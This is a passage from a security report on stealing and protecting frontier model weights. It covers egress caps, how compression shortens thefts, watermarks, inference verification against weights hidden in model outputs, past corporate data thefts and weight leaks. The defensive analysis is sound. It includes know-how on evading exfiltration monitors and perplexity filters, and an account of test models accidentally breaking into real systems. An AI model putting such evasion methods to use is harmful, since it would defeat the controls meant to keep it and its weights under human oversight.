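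The most demanding version is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that the non-profit SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The draft adds its own guidance to SC-7(10), a control against exfiltration in the US government's standard catalogue of security measures. Under this guidance, companies would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, and the limit has to hold even if every attempt at theft goes undetected. Companies also have to monitor the traffic and regularly test whether they can get data out.

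Thiergart and colleagues explicitly adopt the second premise, that models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and their guidance requires other controls where this isn't true. It gives no figure for the limit, which each company has to set according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The assumption is reasonable for the case they mainly consider, a laboratory that uses its best model for its own automated research, because most of the output goes to other machines inside the protected network and no customers are waiting for it.

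The guidance suggests several ways to stay under the limit. A company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, remove a model's reasoning before sending its answers, or send out summaries instead of full results. The protected model could also write only a general plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to carry it out.

Training across several sites is much harder to fit under such a limit. Each enclave has to be in one building, and enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection. In ordinary training, groups of processors work on different data and exchange gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that the gradients for a 671-billion-parameter model take up about 1.3 terabytes. The processors exchange them at every step, perhaps every ten seconds. A connection fast enough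 for this could also carry the weights out in seconds.

Some training methods exchange data much less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one that exchanged data once every 500 steps, which cut the total sent from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. But each exchange still includes a number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of carrying these updates between buildings on encrypted drives once a day, and list the effect on training across sites as an open question.

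## What weakens the protection that size gives

The theft times above apply only if a thief sends every byte of the weights over the capped connection. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can send far less data. A thief can also avoid the connection altogether, for example by carrying out a drive.

### How far the weights can shrink

Lossless compression helps a thief very little. Nikulin (2026) found in *Unweight*, a technical report from the internet company Cloudflare, that 8 of the 16 bits in a typical weight carry only about 2.6 bits of information, while the other 8 look almost random and so can hardly be compressed. The report's compression method made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 15 to 22 percent smaller, according to Cloudflare's *Unweight* announcement. Even with a 22 percent reduction, a terabyte of weights would still fill about 780 gigabytes, and sending it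 at 1 megabit per second would take 72 days instead of 93.

Quantization saves much more space because it throws detail away. A company that quantizes a model for its customers needs the result to run quickly and work immediately. A thief can be more patient, and can repair the damaged model by training it for a while after the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small the file can get under these looser requirements. They claim that an attacker could make it 16 to 100 times smaller "with minimal trade-offs". An earlier version from 2024, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed up to 16 times.

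The researchers compressed two of Alibaba's small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, and briefly trained each one to repair the damage. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to send a trillion-parameter model, compressed to the same number of bits per parameter, at 1 megabit per second. The experiment doesn't show that a model of that size would keep its quality when compressed this much.

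| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU before | MMLU after | Time for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 | 23 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 | 13 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 | 7 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 | 35 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 | 26 days |
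| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 | 17 days |

The 16-fold claim comes from the second row, where the model lost only 1.6 points. But going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to a 14-fold reduction (16 ÷ 1.15 = 13.9). The 1-terabyte model in the running example already uses 8 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it only about 7-fold, to 144 gigabytes. That cuts the theft from 93 days to 13, whereas a 16-fold reduction would cut it to about 6.

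Repairing Qwen2-1.5B took 1 billion tokens, about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion used in its original training. The same repair applied to random weights produced a model that scored 25.6, no better than guessing, so the compressed weights had preserved most of the model's ability.

Qwen2-7B did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. But Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model is harder to compress or needed more repair training.

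None of the MMLU results comes near a 100-fold reduction. The evidence for that end of the range comes from Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers compressed but lacked the resources to evaluate fully. The average squared difference between its original and compressed weights stayed low even at 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be a 160-fold reduction.

A small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee a working model. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) point out in *ThinkBit*, a Microsoft study, that rounding does much more damage in some layers than in others. At 0.1 bits per parameter, Llama-3-70B would fit in 875 megabytes, the size of a 1.75-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. It would be surprising if such a small file kept the full model's abilities, and only testing its answers could show that it did.

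### Do larger models compress more easily?

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, which would weaken the protection that size gives the largest ones. Their evidence is again the error in the weights, which fell as model size increased across the Pythia models and was much lower for Llama-3-70B than for Llama-3-8B.

The amount of training seems to work in the other direction. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that quantizing a finished model does more damage the more data the model has seen. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same in the Pythia models and fitted a formula to it:

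added loss ≈ b × D^0.53

Here D is the number of training tokens and b is a constant. Ten times as much training data makes the damage about 3.4 times as large. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so the larger ones had fewer training tokens per parameter, which may explain part of the pattern Brown and colleagues saw. Developers now use far more training data than Pythia had. But neither study of training data examined whether a thief could repair the model afterwards, and Kumar and colleagues checked their predictions only on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

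*QMoE* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) compressed a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, the size of the one in the running example, from 3.2 terabytes to under 160 gigabytes, or 0.8 bits per parameter, with what the paper calls minor accuracy loss. The compression took less than a day on a single GPU. However, the model was an early mixture of experts and far less capable than today's models.

Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) compressed Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, using a method designed mainly for 2 to 3 bits per parameter. In *GSQ*, they describe the result as close to lossless. At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 250 gigabytes, which would take 23 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

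Results below 2 bits are harder to judge, because most of them come from multiple-choice and other short tests. *BTC-LLM* (2025), for example, reports accuracy close to the original model's at 1.11 and even 0.9 bits per parameter. Such scores can mislead. When Sukthanker and Cameron removed various steps from their own 2-bit method, a small model's average on seven question-answering tasks stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 43.0 to between 28.4 and 37.0. A model that loses 1.6 points on MMLU could therefore have lost much more of its ability to reason.

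A careful method can compress a model to about 2 bits per weight with only a small loss of accuracy. Sukthanker and Cameron reduced a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 gigabytes to 3.74, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 97.5 to 94.8.

A developer should therefore set its cap by the size of a compressed copy. It can reasonably assume two bits per parameter if the thief wants a nearly undamaged model, or more cautiously 1.15. At 1.15 bits, the research cluster that sends out 1 gigabyte a day would lose a trillion-parameter model in 144 days rather than 2.7 years. A site as busy as DeepSeek's service in early 2025 would lose it in about 10 hours rather than three days. To keep the model secret for a year without relying on detection, the developer would have to lower its cap on average outflow from 2.7 gigabytes a day to less than 0.4.

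### What a shorter theft does to the chance of detection

If a security team has the same chance p of discovering the thief each day, the chance that the thief gets through T days unnoticed is:

(1 − p)^T

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 1 percent, a thief has a 37 percent chance of escaping notice when the theft takes 100 days and a 93 percent chance when it takes 7. In the running example, compressing the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter shortens the theft from 93 days to 13, which raises the thief's chance of escaping notice from 39 percent to 88 percent.

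The effect of compression depends heavily on how good the security team is. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, because they expect attackers to adjust their activity to keep it low. At that rate, a thief would have a 91 percent chance of going undetected for the 93 days an uncompressed theft takes. Compression would shorten the theft to 13 days and raise the chance to 99 percent. If the daily chance of detection were 10 percent, an uncompressed theft would almost certainly fail, but a compressed one would succeed about a quarter of the time.

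Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of p, and it's unlikely to stay constant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the extra attention a thief might attract by sending more data each day. Compressing the weights on the developer's own machines also takes computing work that someone could notice. But a thief with a smaller file could spread its 144 gigabytes over the same 93 days and use only a seventh of the bandwidth, which might lower the risk of being caught each day.

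### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens with a penalty for similarities between different rows of its weight tables. The penalty made the weights 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. If a trillion-parameter model's compressed file grew by the full 10 percent, the 13-day theft would take about a day longer.

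A second defence is a variant of Greenblatt's idea of regularly shuffling the neurons. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could get around it by converting the pieces of the weights collected on different days to a standard form. They recovered one layer of a small model easily, but recovering all the layers together was much harder. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent, and they thought a sophisticated attacker could filter the noise out. They concluded that the defence isn't enough on its own.

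A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that encodes a short message. In one experiment, the message was 128 bits long and gave the time and the data centre or server where the copy was in use. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the owner can read the message and learn where the leak happened. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single GPU, and the message was still fully readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens.

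That test was much gentler than the training a thief would use to repair a compressed copy, since the researchers' own repair training used between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They also didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. Even a perfect watermark only helps after the theft, and the owner has to examine the stolen weights to read it, which an intelligence service could prevent by keeping them on its own computers.

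### Checking that the answers are genuine

A thief who has taken over a model's servers may try to hide the weights in answers to customers, because those answers have to leave the data centre. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes a simple defence, in which a small language model scores all outgoing text and any that is too improbable is blocked or flagged. A skilled attacker can get past such a filter by hiding the weights in text that looks natural.

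*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter check, which tests whether an answer is exactly what the model would have produced. A model's software chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices, so anyone with the same weights, question and seed can repeat them. The developer logs all three with each answer. A separate, well-protected server then regenerates a random sample of the answers and looks for tokens that don't match.

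The match is never perfect, because small rounding differences between machines occasionally change which token is chosen. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the answers, only one token ever came next. A thief can hide data only in the few places where the checking server would accept more than one token. A choice among k acceptable tokens carries at most log₂(k) bits, which is 1 bit for two tokens and none for one. An unchecked token can carry nearly 17 bits.

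Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chatbot prompts. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing text's capacity without triggering the check, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, a 1-terabyte theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days.

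The check takes fairly little compute because the server already has the complete answer and can examine every token in a single pass instead of generating them one by one. The server also doesn't need to check every message. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

False alarms may be a bigger problem, and the paper gives two different rates for them, below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If a developer checked every token from a service that produces 168 billion a day, as DeepSeek's did, the first rate would mean up to 1.7 billion false alarms a day and the second about 17 million. The developer would have to look for patterns across many alarms, and the researchers leave open how best to combine them.

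The 200-fold figure also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the checking server, the logs or the seeds, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no side channel, such as the timing of messages. A determined attacker might find prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary ones do. Many services also speed up their models with a second, smaller model that drafts tokens, and the experiments didn't include this. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has one more machine to guard, although that machine's output can be extremely small.

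The method detects a theft but doesn't stop one unless the developer holds back answers until they pass the check. Still, it's much stronger than the defences that alter the weights. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's developer interface sends out a terabyte every 6.4 hours. A 200-fold slowdown would stretch that to 53 days, though a thief who compressed the model to 1.15 bits per parameter would need nearly 8 days.

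### Drives, backups and approved transfers

Size offers almost no protection against someone carrying the weights out of the building. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, as much data as a connection running constantly at 93 megabits per second moves in a day. A network cap doesn't limit what people carry out, which is why Greenblatt's design includes searches and scans.

Encrypting the weights protects them only if the key is stored separately and doesn't leak. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then needs only the key from the main one. Sending a 256-bit key takes less than a thousandth of a second, even over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. A cap on data leaving the main servers doesn't stop this attack, because the large file never passes through them. The developer has to protect its backups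 and its key management service as carefully as the servers that run the model.

Approved transfers to other sites and cloud partners are harder to deal with because they need an exception to the cap. A thief who can use this faster route gets the complete, uncompressed model. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a malicious employee, or someone using an employee's account, uses valid credentials to send a full checkpoint to outside storage. A careless fine-tuning job could also leave weights where everyone on a shared cluster can read them.

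For these transfers, the developer mainly needs to control who can read the file at the other end. It can encrypt each copy so that only approved hardware at the destination can open it, require several people to approve each transfer, and allow transfers only to destinations on a fixed list. If it sends encrypted drives instead, it has to guard them on the way.

### Images, voice and video

A cap also becomes weaker when customers want more than text, because the developer has to raise it to let their data through. Brown and colleagues modelled a service with 100 million daily users and a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, which is 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. They assumed the thief could use at most 0.02 percent of the outgoing data. The table applies their formula at that upper limit.

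| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Time to steal the full file | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, with one image | 1.5 megabytes | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, with 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, with 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

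The last column makes the pessimistic assumption of a 32-fold reduction, to 0.5 bits per parameter. That is lower than any of the Qwen2 results, and the researchers call it extreme. The video row describes a possible future in which people talk to animated assistants, not how most customers use AI now. The kind of output matters far more than compression. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, and adding half an hour of video as well as voice speeds it up nearly 40,000-fold.

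A developer can avoid much of this by having the language model send only text to a separate group of servers, which turn it into speech or pictures. The language model's own connection can then keep a low cap. Karvonen suggests using small models to compress images and audio before they leave, which would also make hidden data easier to spot. Separation doesn't help when the model worth stealing produces video itself, because the servers that hold its weights then need the fast connection.

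## What past thefts of large digital files show

The theft times in the last two sections come from arithmetic and laboratory tests. Real thefts of large files from companies give some idea of whether size has protected files in practice. Most of these cases involve films, games and source code, because nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights.

### Eight thefts from companies

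Thieves who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate how much they took, so the last column of the table gives the basis for each volume. Slack, which appears twice, is a messaging service that many companies use for internal discussion and file sharing.

| Company | Volume | Route | Time taken | How it came to light | Basis for the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 100 terabytes | Phishing emails and stolen logins | About two months inside the network | The attackers wiped computers and put a threat on the screens | Attackers' claim; they published a small part |
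| HBO, 2017 | 1.5 terabytes | Hijacked employee accounts | Roughly May to July | The thief emailed the company to demand money | Thief's claim; HBO confirmed a theft but not its size |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | 780 gigabytes | A stolen login cookie, then a trick played on IT support | Not public | The thieves advertised the files on hacker forums | Thieves' claim; they later put about 750 gigabytes online |
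| Nvidia, 2022 | 1 terabyte | Not public | About a week, by the thieves' account | Nvidia noticed an intrusion, and the thieves then boasted of it | Thieves' claim; they published a small part |
| Rockstar Games, 2022 | About 90 video clips, a few gigabytes | The company's Slack | Not public | The thief posted the clips on a fan forum | The clips themselves, which Rockstar confirmed were genuine |
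| Google, 2022–23 | More than 1,000 files | An employee's uploads to his own cloud account | Just under a year | Google looked into a later upload and his outside business | Indictment; trial evidence covered over 2,000 pages |
| Insomniac Games, 2023 | 1.67 terabytes | Not public | Not public | A ransomware group announced the theft and offered the files for sale | The group published nearly all of it |
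| Disney, 2024 | 1.1 terabytes | Malware on an employee's own computer, then Slack | Within one month | The thief threatened the employee, then published the files | Thief's plea agreement |

The figures for Insomniac, Disney and Electronic Arts are the most reliable. The Insomniac and Disney thefts each exceeded a terabyte, and the Electronic Arts theft was about three-quarters of a terabyte. Sony's attackers claimed to have taken 100 terabytes, equal to a hundred copies of the 1-terabyte model in the running example, but no one else has confirmed that figure.

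None of these thefts required an exceptionally fast connection. If the Disney thief spread his downloads over the whole of May 2024, they averaged about 3.3 megabits per second, less than many people use to stream a film. If the Nvidia thieves really took a terabyte in a week, they would have needed about 13 megabits per second. Taking 100 terabytes from Sony over ten weeks would have required about 130 megabits per second, which may not stand out at a studio that sends films between offices.

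The thieves weren't all exceptional either. The US government attributed the Sony attack to North Korea, but a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old, broke into Rockstar while on bail over the Nvidia hack. Police had taken his laptop, so he used a hotel television, an Amazon Fire Stick and a phone.

No public account of these eight thefts describes a hard cap on the victim's outgoing data. Companies rarely publish details of their defences, so one of them may have had a cap, but this seems unlikely because film studios and game developers routinely send large files to outside partners. At 1 megabit per second, the Disney theft would have taken 102 days and the Insomniac theft 155, even if the thief had used the whole connection, but a cap that low would also have made the companies' own work nearly impossible. The cases are therefore good evidence that size does little to protect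 files on an unrestricted connection, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how well caps work.

These cases also don't apply directly to weights because most of the thieves would have had something valuable even if they had been interrupted halfway through. A thief with a tenth of Disney's messages would have had plenty to publish. The theft of a few gigabytes of clips from Rockstar did serious harm, and the company told the court that recovering from the hack cost it $5 million. Half a model's weights, by contrast, won't run, so a cap that cuts a theft short should work better for weights than it would have for any of the companies in the table.

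### How an outsider took 1.1 terabytes from Disney

In early 2024 Ryan Kramer posted a program online that he described as a tool for making AI art. According to the US Justice Department, the program contained a malicious file that gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. A Disney employee downloaded it that spring on their own computer.

Kramer could then open the account where the employee stored personal and work passwords. One was for Disney's Slack, and that login was enough to reach thousands of internal channels. In May he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes from them. In July he contacted the employee, pretended to belong to a Russian activist group called NullBulge, and threatened to release everything. The employee didn't answer, and Kramer published the files on July 12.

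At least six weeks passed between the download and the publication. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that Disney noticed the download as it happened, and Kramer could have stayed quiet much longer if he had wanted the files for himself.

A cap on traffic leaving Disney's own buildings wouldn't have slowed Kramer, because the files went straight from Slack's servers to his computer. A model developer has the same problem if it caps the outflow from its own data centre but a cloud partner holds another copy of the weights on a fast connection. Kramer also didn't have to defeat Disney's network security, because he used a valid login that gave access to far more than one person needed. RAND's restricted interfaces are meant to prevent such broad access.

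### How an engineer took Google's secrets in small files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU-based systems, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but the charges didn't concern model weights.

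According to the March 2024 indictment, Linwei Ding avoided attention by copying text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files, and uploading those. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a second indictment in 2025. At the trial, they presented over 2,000 pages.

Nobody has published the total size of Ding's files, but it must have been much smaller than in the other cases. Even at a generous 1 megabyte per file, 1,000 files would total 1 gigabyte, or about 3 megabytes a day over nearly a year. The research cluster in the earlier example legitimately sends out 1 gigabyte a day. A limit designed to keep a terabyte of weights inside would have let all of Ding's files through.

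Physical controls didn't work well either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes how an intern used Ding's badge at Google's office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, a company he had founded there. Zhisuan proposed to build systems for training large models. In a document he circulated in November 2023, Ding cited experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and told investors that Zhisuan would copy the platform, improve it and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

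Google started to find out in December 2023, when it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google did not search the history of his network activity until it learned, later that month, that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads, the first about 19 months old. By that time he had also downloaded the files to his own computer.

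A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended at the time of the thefts that the Chinese government would benefit.

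The trade secret convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and over $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

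Ding's case is more relevant to the theft of know-how than to the theft of weights. Insiders have also taken large volumes of data, though usually on drives rather than over a network. In 2016, FBI agents searched the home of Harold Martin, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, and seized about 50 terabytes of data along with boxes of paper. He had been taking material for around 20 years. Much of the data may have been ordinary personal data, but the case shows that someone who can carry things out of the building can take large volumes with little difficulty.

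### Model weights that have leaked

Three well-known leaks involved model weights. All three models were much smaller than today's largest, and only one was taken from its developer in a break-in.

In October 2022 someone broke into the GitHub account and other repositories of NovelAI, a company that sold a service for writing stories and generating images. A package of about 50 gigabytes soon appeared on file-sharing networks. It included the company's source code and the weights of its image models, which were versions of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion that it had tuned for anime pictures. One of those models took up only a few gigabytes, so size can't have delayed the thief much. The same intrusion reached both the weights and the code, which gave the thief nearly everything needed to run the models.

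The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it. Meta had decided to share them with academics and other approved researchers who applied. Somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download all four versions, which had between 7 and 65 billion parameters and together took up about 220 gigabytes. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall the ones people had already downloaded.

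Nobody has publicly established who leaked LLaMA, but one of the approved recipients probably passed on the files. An egress limit couldn't have prevented this, because Meta had sent the weights out itself.

In January 2024, an unfamiliar account posted a Mistral model known as Miqu on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model available only through the company's paid service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed quite openly.

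The leaked files were quantized, and the largest took up roughly 50 gigabytes, while the 70-billion-parameter original would have taken 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Mensch said that the leaked version carried a watermark, so Mistral may have been able to tell which customer it came from, but the watermark didn't prevent the leak or get the model back. Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader give Mistral credit, and didn't demand that Hugging Face delete the files.

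The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are mainly evidence about the risk of sharing weights. At 1 megabit per second, LLaMA's 220 gigabytes would have taken about 20 days to send, and the largest Miqu file less than five. The speed of the developers' own connections made no difference, though, because the researchers Meta had approved and Mistral's customer already had lawful copies outside the developers' control. Once a developer gives outsiders readable copies, the security of the weights depends on every recipient protecting them.

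### The public record on closed frontier weights

By late November 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed. On September 30, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the danger of such theft. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

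Khanna argued that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. Alper, writing for Reuters, noted that few thefts of weights are known, while there are many reports of Chinese companies training models on the outputs of American ones. The five companies didn't immediately respond to her questions, and Khanna seems to have received no public reply.

In its filing that autumn for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that state-backed hackers or insiders could gain access to its models, and that someone could take a job there under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't an admission that any of this has happened.

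A November 20 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. None of its five headline findings is specifically about stolen weights. The report has a classified annex, so the committee may know of incidents that it can't publish.

The closest recent case was at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks said in its first notice that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. A month later, Fireworks corrected this, saying the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited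 set of accounts.

The AI company Fireworks was hacked a second time before it had finished investigating the first intrusion. The intruders first attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it on October 24 to reach those machines and run their own program (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said this breach involved tens of thousands of files. The Russian business site Инк reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also mentions them.

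Intruders probably reached some companies' private weights in 2026. Fireworks hasn't disclosed which models they were, how large the files were, or how much the intruders copied. No public evidence connects the files to a leading closed model. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which the intruders could have downloaded for free. If other customers also ran open-weight models, they could still have lost the results of their own fine-tuning.

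The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks believes they were "LLMjacking", which means using someone else's access to AI models at the victim's expense. Google's security researchers have seen such attacks run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A criminal who can run models on a victim's account has less reason to spend days copying a model and then find servers to run it on.

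Both Fireworks intrusions fit RAND's warning that a thief will look for the least protected copy. In the second, there were also two companies between the customer and the machine. A customer might not know about this arrangement and could hardly inspect it.

### The thefts that nobody hears about

In six of the eight corporate cases, the public learned of the theft because the thieves wanted it to. They demanded money, advertised the files or posted them for attention. A state that stole a model's weights to use in its own laboratories would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

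A list of known thefts can be badly distorted when some kinds of theft become public more often than others. Suppose that extortionists carry out 20 thefts, all of which become public, while spies carry out 80, of which only 4 do. Extortionists would then account for 83 percent of the known thefts. Someone who studied the list would conclude that spies were a minor problem, even though they had committed 80 percent of all the thefts.

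An accident during Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking ability gives some evidence of how often victims miss an intrusion. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Two of the three didn't know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents only by searching more than 141,000 test records after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem.

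Three organisations are too few to give a reliable rate. The models got in through weak passwords and services with no login, so these targets weren't well defended, and Anthropic found no sign that sensitive information had been stolen. A large AI company should notice more, but large companies miss intrusions too. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that Uber's alerts never fired when an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence details.

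Some victims know about an intrusion but don't disclose it. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but didn't inform the public or the FBI, partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government. Outsiders learned of the intrusion more than a year after it happened, and only because people told the newspaper about it. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

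The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Let q be someone's estimate, before looking at the public record, of the chance that a leading model's weights have been stolen. Let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. After finding no report of one, the estimate should become:

q × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − q × d)

If q is 30 percent and d is 10 percent, the estimate is about 28 percent, so the silence hardly matters. If d is 90 percent, the estimate falls to about 4 percent. Nobody has good figures for either quantity, but d is probably low for a theft by a capable state, as RAND's interviews suggested.

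Failed thefts are missing from the record as well, which biases it in the other direction. If an intruder starts copying a terabyte of weights, runs into an egress limit and gives up, the developer has little reason to announce it. An attacker who sees the size of the file and chooses an easier target leaves no trace. We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often size has prevented a theft, because they include only thefts in which something was taken. Khanna asked the companies about attempts as well as successful thefts, and even rough answers would be more useful on this point than more examples of famous hacks.

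## What a thief needs besides the weights

In 2024, RAND argued that someone who has stolen a model's weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture to use them. RAND estimated that inference would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (It converts this to about $0.0065 "per word", but by its own ratio of three words to four tokens, that must be the price of a thousand words.) It also thought a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

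RAND's claim is roughly right for a thief who only wants to ask a stolen model questions, but it leaves out the tokenizer, the serving software and the engineers needed to make everything work together. A thief who wants to run the model as an agent also needs tools and instructions for it.

| Input | Whether it is secret at a closed developer | What a thief could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and settings | Yes, but small and known to many employees | What the weights reveal, plus guesses based on public models |
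| Tokenizer | Only at some developers | Nothing, because the model works only with its own |
| Serving software | Usually | Open-source programs, adapted to the model |
| Accelerators | No | Rented or owned chips from several makers |
| Engineers | No | People with experience of large open-weight models |
| Agent tools and instructions | Partly | Open-source tools, probably with worse results |

Developers of open-weight models usually publish most of what outsiders need to run them. Their releases therefore show how quickly outsiders can get a very large model running with the developer's help, which a thief wouldn't have.

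### Architecture, settings and tokenizer

A weight file usually stores the numbers in labelled tables, whose sizes reveal a lot about the model's structure. But some of the design isn't in the weights. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 sub-networks in each of its mixture-of-experts layers and uses 16 of them for each token. Someone with only the weights could count the 896 sub-networks, but Moonshot stores the number 16 as a setting in a separate file.

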